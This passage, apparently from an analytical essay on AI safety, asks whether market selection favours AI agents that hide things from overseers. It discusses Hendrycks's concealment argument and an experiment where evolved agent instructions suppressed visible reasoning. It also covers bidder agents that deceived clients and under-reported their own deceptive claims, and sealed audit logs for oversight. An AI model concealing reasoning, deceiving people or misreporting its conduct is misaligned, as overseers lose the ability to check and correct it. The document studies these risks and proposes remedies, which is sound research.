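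His clearest example compares an agent that must not break the law with one that must not get caught breaking it. The second has all the first's options and a few more, so it should usually do better. If this is right, competition directly rewards concealment from overseers, because the extra options help the agent only while nobody sees it use them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, gives a different reason to expect opacity. It counts AIs as selfish if they help people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be less interpretable. In that case, opacity spreads because it comes with greater ability, even if it gives the agent no leverage over rivals.

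Hendrycks's example of the lawless agent overlooks the value of commitment. An agent that can prove it is unable to cheat has fewer options, but partners may offer it deals they would refuse a more flexible agent. The lawless agent gains only where partners cannot tell it from a lawful one or have nobody else to deal with.

Boudry and Friederich make a broader objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but compare it to the breeding of domestic animals. People choose with foresight which systems to copy, and they may favour obedient, docile ones. Developers also borrow ideas from competing products and redesign systems in large jumps, whereas typical Darwinian evolution works through small inherited changes. Fierce market competition therefore need not produce selfish machines. But Boudry and Friederich agree with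 Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision would be very dangerous.

The disagreement continued in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, they want humans to keep complete central control over how AI systems reproduce. Boudry replied in a published commentary that evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat.

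The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists selection pressures as one of seven risk factors, alongside others such as information asymmetries and commitment problems. The reply about domestication applies here too, since a selection pressure matters only if the people who choose agents fail to notice or correct its effects.

### Breeding for silence

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how people who breed AI agents can get traits they never asked for. In the experiment, twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer, but nobody told the agents how payment worked. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. Another copy of the model wrote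 the new agent's instructions by varying those of a profitable agent.

One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other did not fine mistakes but charged one unit per token, a small piece of text that a model writes. In the second market, an agent that used 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, lost 209 each round and went bankrupt in the fifth.

| | First round | Last round, market that fines mistakes | Last round, market that charges for text |
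|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37% | 94% | 10% |
| Tokens per answer | about 310 | 443 | 160 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to get long multiplications right, so selecting for brevity also made it less accurate. Accuracy drifted upwards in a comparison group without selection, which makes the collapse harder to attribute to chance changes in the instructions.

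The instructions that evolved in the first market included "you think out loud", while those in the second included "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation" and "Silence is mandatory". An overseer would have had much less to read in the second market. The cause was the monetary cost of written reasoning rather than strategy, because the agents never interacted.

Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure how well anyone could understand the agents. Few real buyers would tolerate a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten, though the danger is greater where nobody checks the work. Still, the study is more direct evidence of selection against visible reasoning than anything in the bargaining studies, and it suggests that the cause is cost rather than leverage. Fining mistakes may be a remedy, since the market that did so kept agents that showed their working.

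### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich's reply depends on what the breeders want, and several groups act as breeders. Developers reward whatever their training measures, but they also need to find faults, which is easier in a system they can read. They can also refuse some kinds of selection. OpenAI's safeguards rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election material through the company's service, though El and Zou found no comparable barrier to training on sales or social media.

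Buyers reward savings they can see. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models users who copy the assistants and instructions of better-performing users. In a market like that, auditable agents spread only if being auditable improves the results others observe. A buyer who considers liability could choose differently. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year through an auditable purchasing agent, and an opaque one would get prices 1 per cent lower, saving $100,000 a year. If the audit trail would prevent a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $3 million legal claim, it is worth $150,000 a year, so the firm should choose the auditable agent.

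Counterparties select against an agent by walking away from it, as other agents did from "The Art of the Deal" in the MIT competition. They reward fair dealing if they can recognise it, but they have no reason to care whether the agent is honest with its owner. Regulators care more about that. American consumer law, for example, prohibits deceptive sales practices. But regulators can punish only what they can prove, so a ban on deception that does not also require records gives a dishonest firm a reason not to keep them.

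None of these studies gives buyers a choice between an auditable agent and a slightly more profitable but unauditable one, so none directly tests whether the market favours transparency. An online marketplace could test this by showing an audit badge on randomly chosen agents and comparing how often customers hire agents with and without the badge.

### Secrets from rivals and records for overseers

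An agent can fairly easily hide its random choices from rivals and still account for them to overseers. Take the agent that guards two servers and inspects one each night:

1. The agent draws a secret random number. It passes the number, with some random padding, through a hash function, which scrambles it in a way that nobody can practically reverse. It sends the result to the overseer as a sealed record.
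2. The overseer replies with a random number of its own. The agent adds the two and inspects the first server if the sum is even and the second if it is odd.
3. The next morning, the agent reveals its number and padding. The overseer repeats the calculation, confirms that the seal matches and checks which server the agent inspected.

An intruder who steals the sealed record learns nothing useful in advance, and neither does a corrupt employee in the overseer's office. The agent cannot pick the draw it wants, because it has to seal its number before it sees the overseer's. The scheme uses standard cryptography and leaves the agent as unpredictable to intruders as a coin toss.

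A negotiating agent could seal its price limit in the same way and open it to an auditor after the deal closes. The auditor could then check whether the agent lied when it told a seller it could not pay more. Firms might still fear leaks, since old limits help rivals guess new ones. Delaying the audit reduces that risk, but it also means catching misconduct late.

A sealed log is less useful when the agent follows no simple rule. The log can preserve everything a language model wrote, but experiments by Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning may be incomplete. Overseers of such agents need ways to examine the model itself as well as the log.

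### Whether concealment spreads

An agent trained to hide things from rivals might begin to hide them from its owner too. Pilgrim and colleagues' market shows that selection on one trait can change another when both depend on the same mechanism. Similarly, El and Zou mention Betley and colleagues' finding that models trained on narrow, unsafe data began to behave deceptively in unrelated situations.

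The nearest evidence about agents in competition comes from Ying and colleagues, who asked AI bidders to identify their own deceptive claims and compared the answers with an auditor's. Bidders that had revised their instructions without guidance, or with guidance to be honest, identified all of their deceptive claims. When the researchers steered the revision towards misleading clients, the bidders also reported on themselves less accurately. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified only 67 per cent of its deceptive claims, and Qwen3-Max 70 per cent.

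That result is worrying, but it concerns rewritten instructions, which an owner can read and delete, rather than changes to the model's weights. Some bidders may also have interpreted "deception" more narrowly after being told to treat it as a tactic. The bidders were also making false claims, whereas a negotiator that declines to state its limit says nothing untrue, and training it to decline seems less likely to affect its honesty elsewhere.

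None of these studies trains an agent to keep secrets from rivals and then measures its honesty towards its owner. An experiment to test this could train three copies of a model to bargain: one free to lie about its limit, one allowed to withhold it but not lie, and one with nothing to hide. All three would report to their owners on deals that went badly, and the researchers would count the false statements and omissions. If only the first copy misled its owner, developers could allow agents to keep secrets in negotiation but forbid them to lie.
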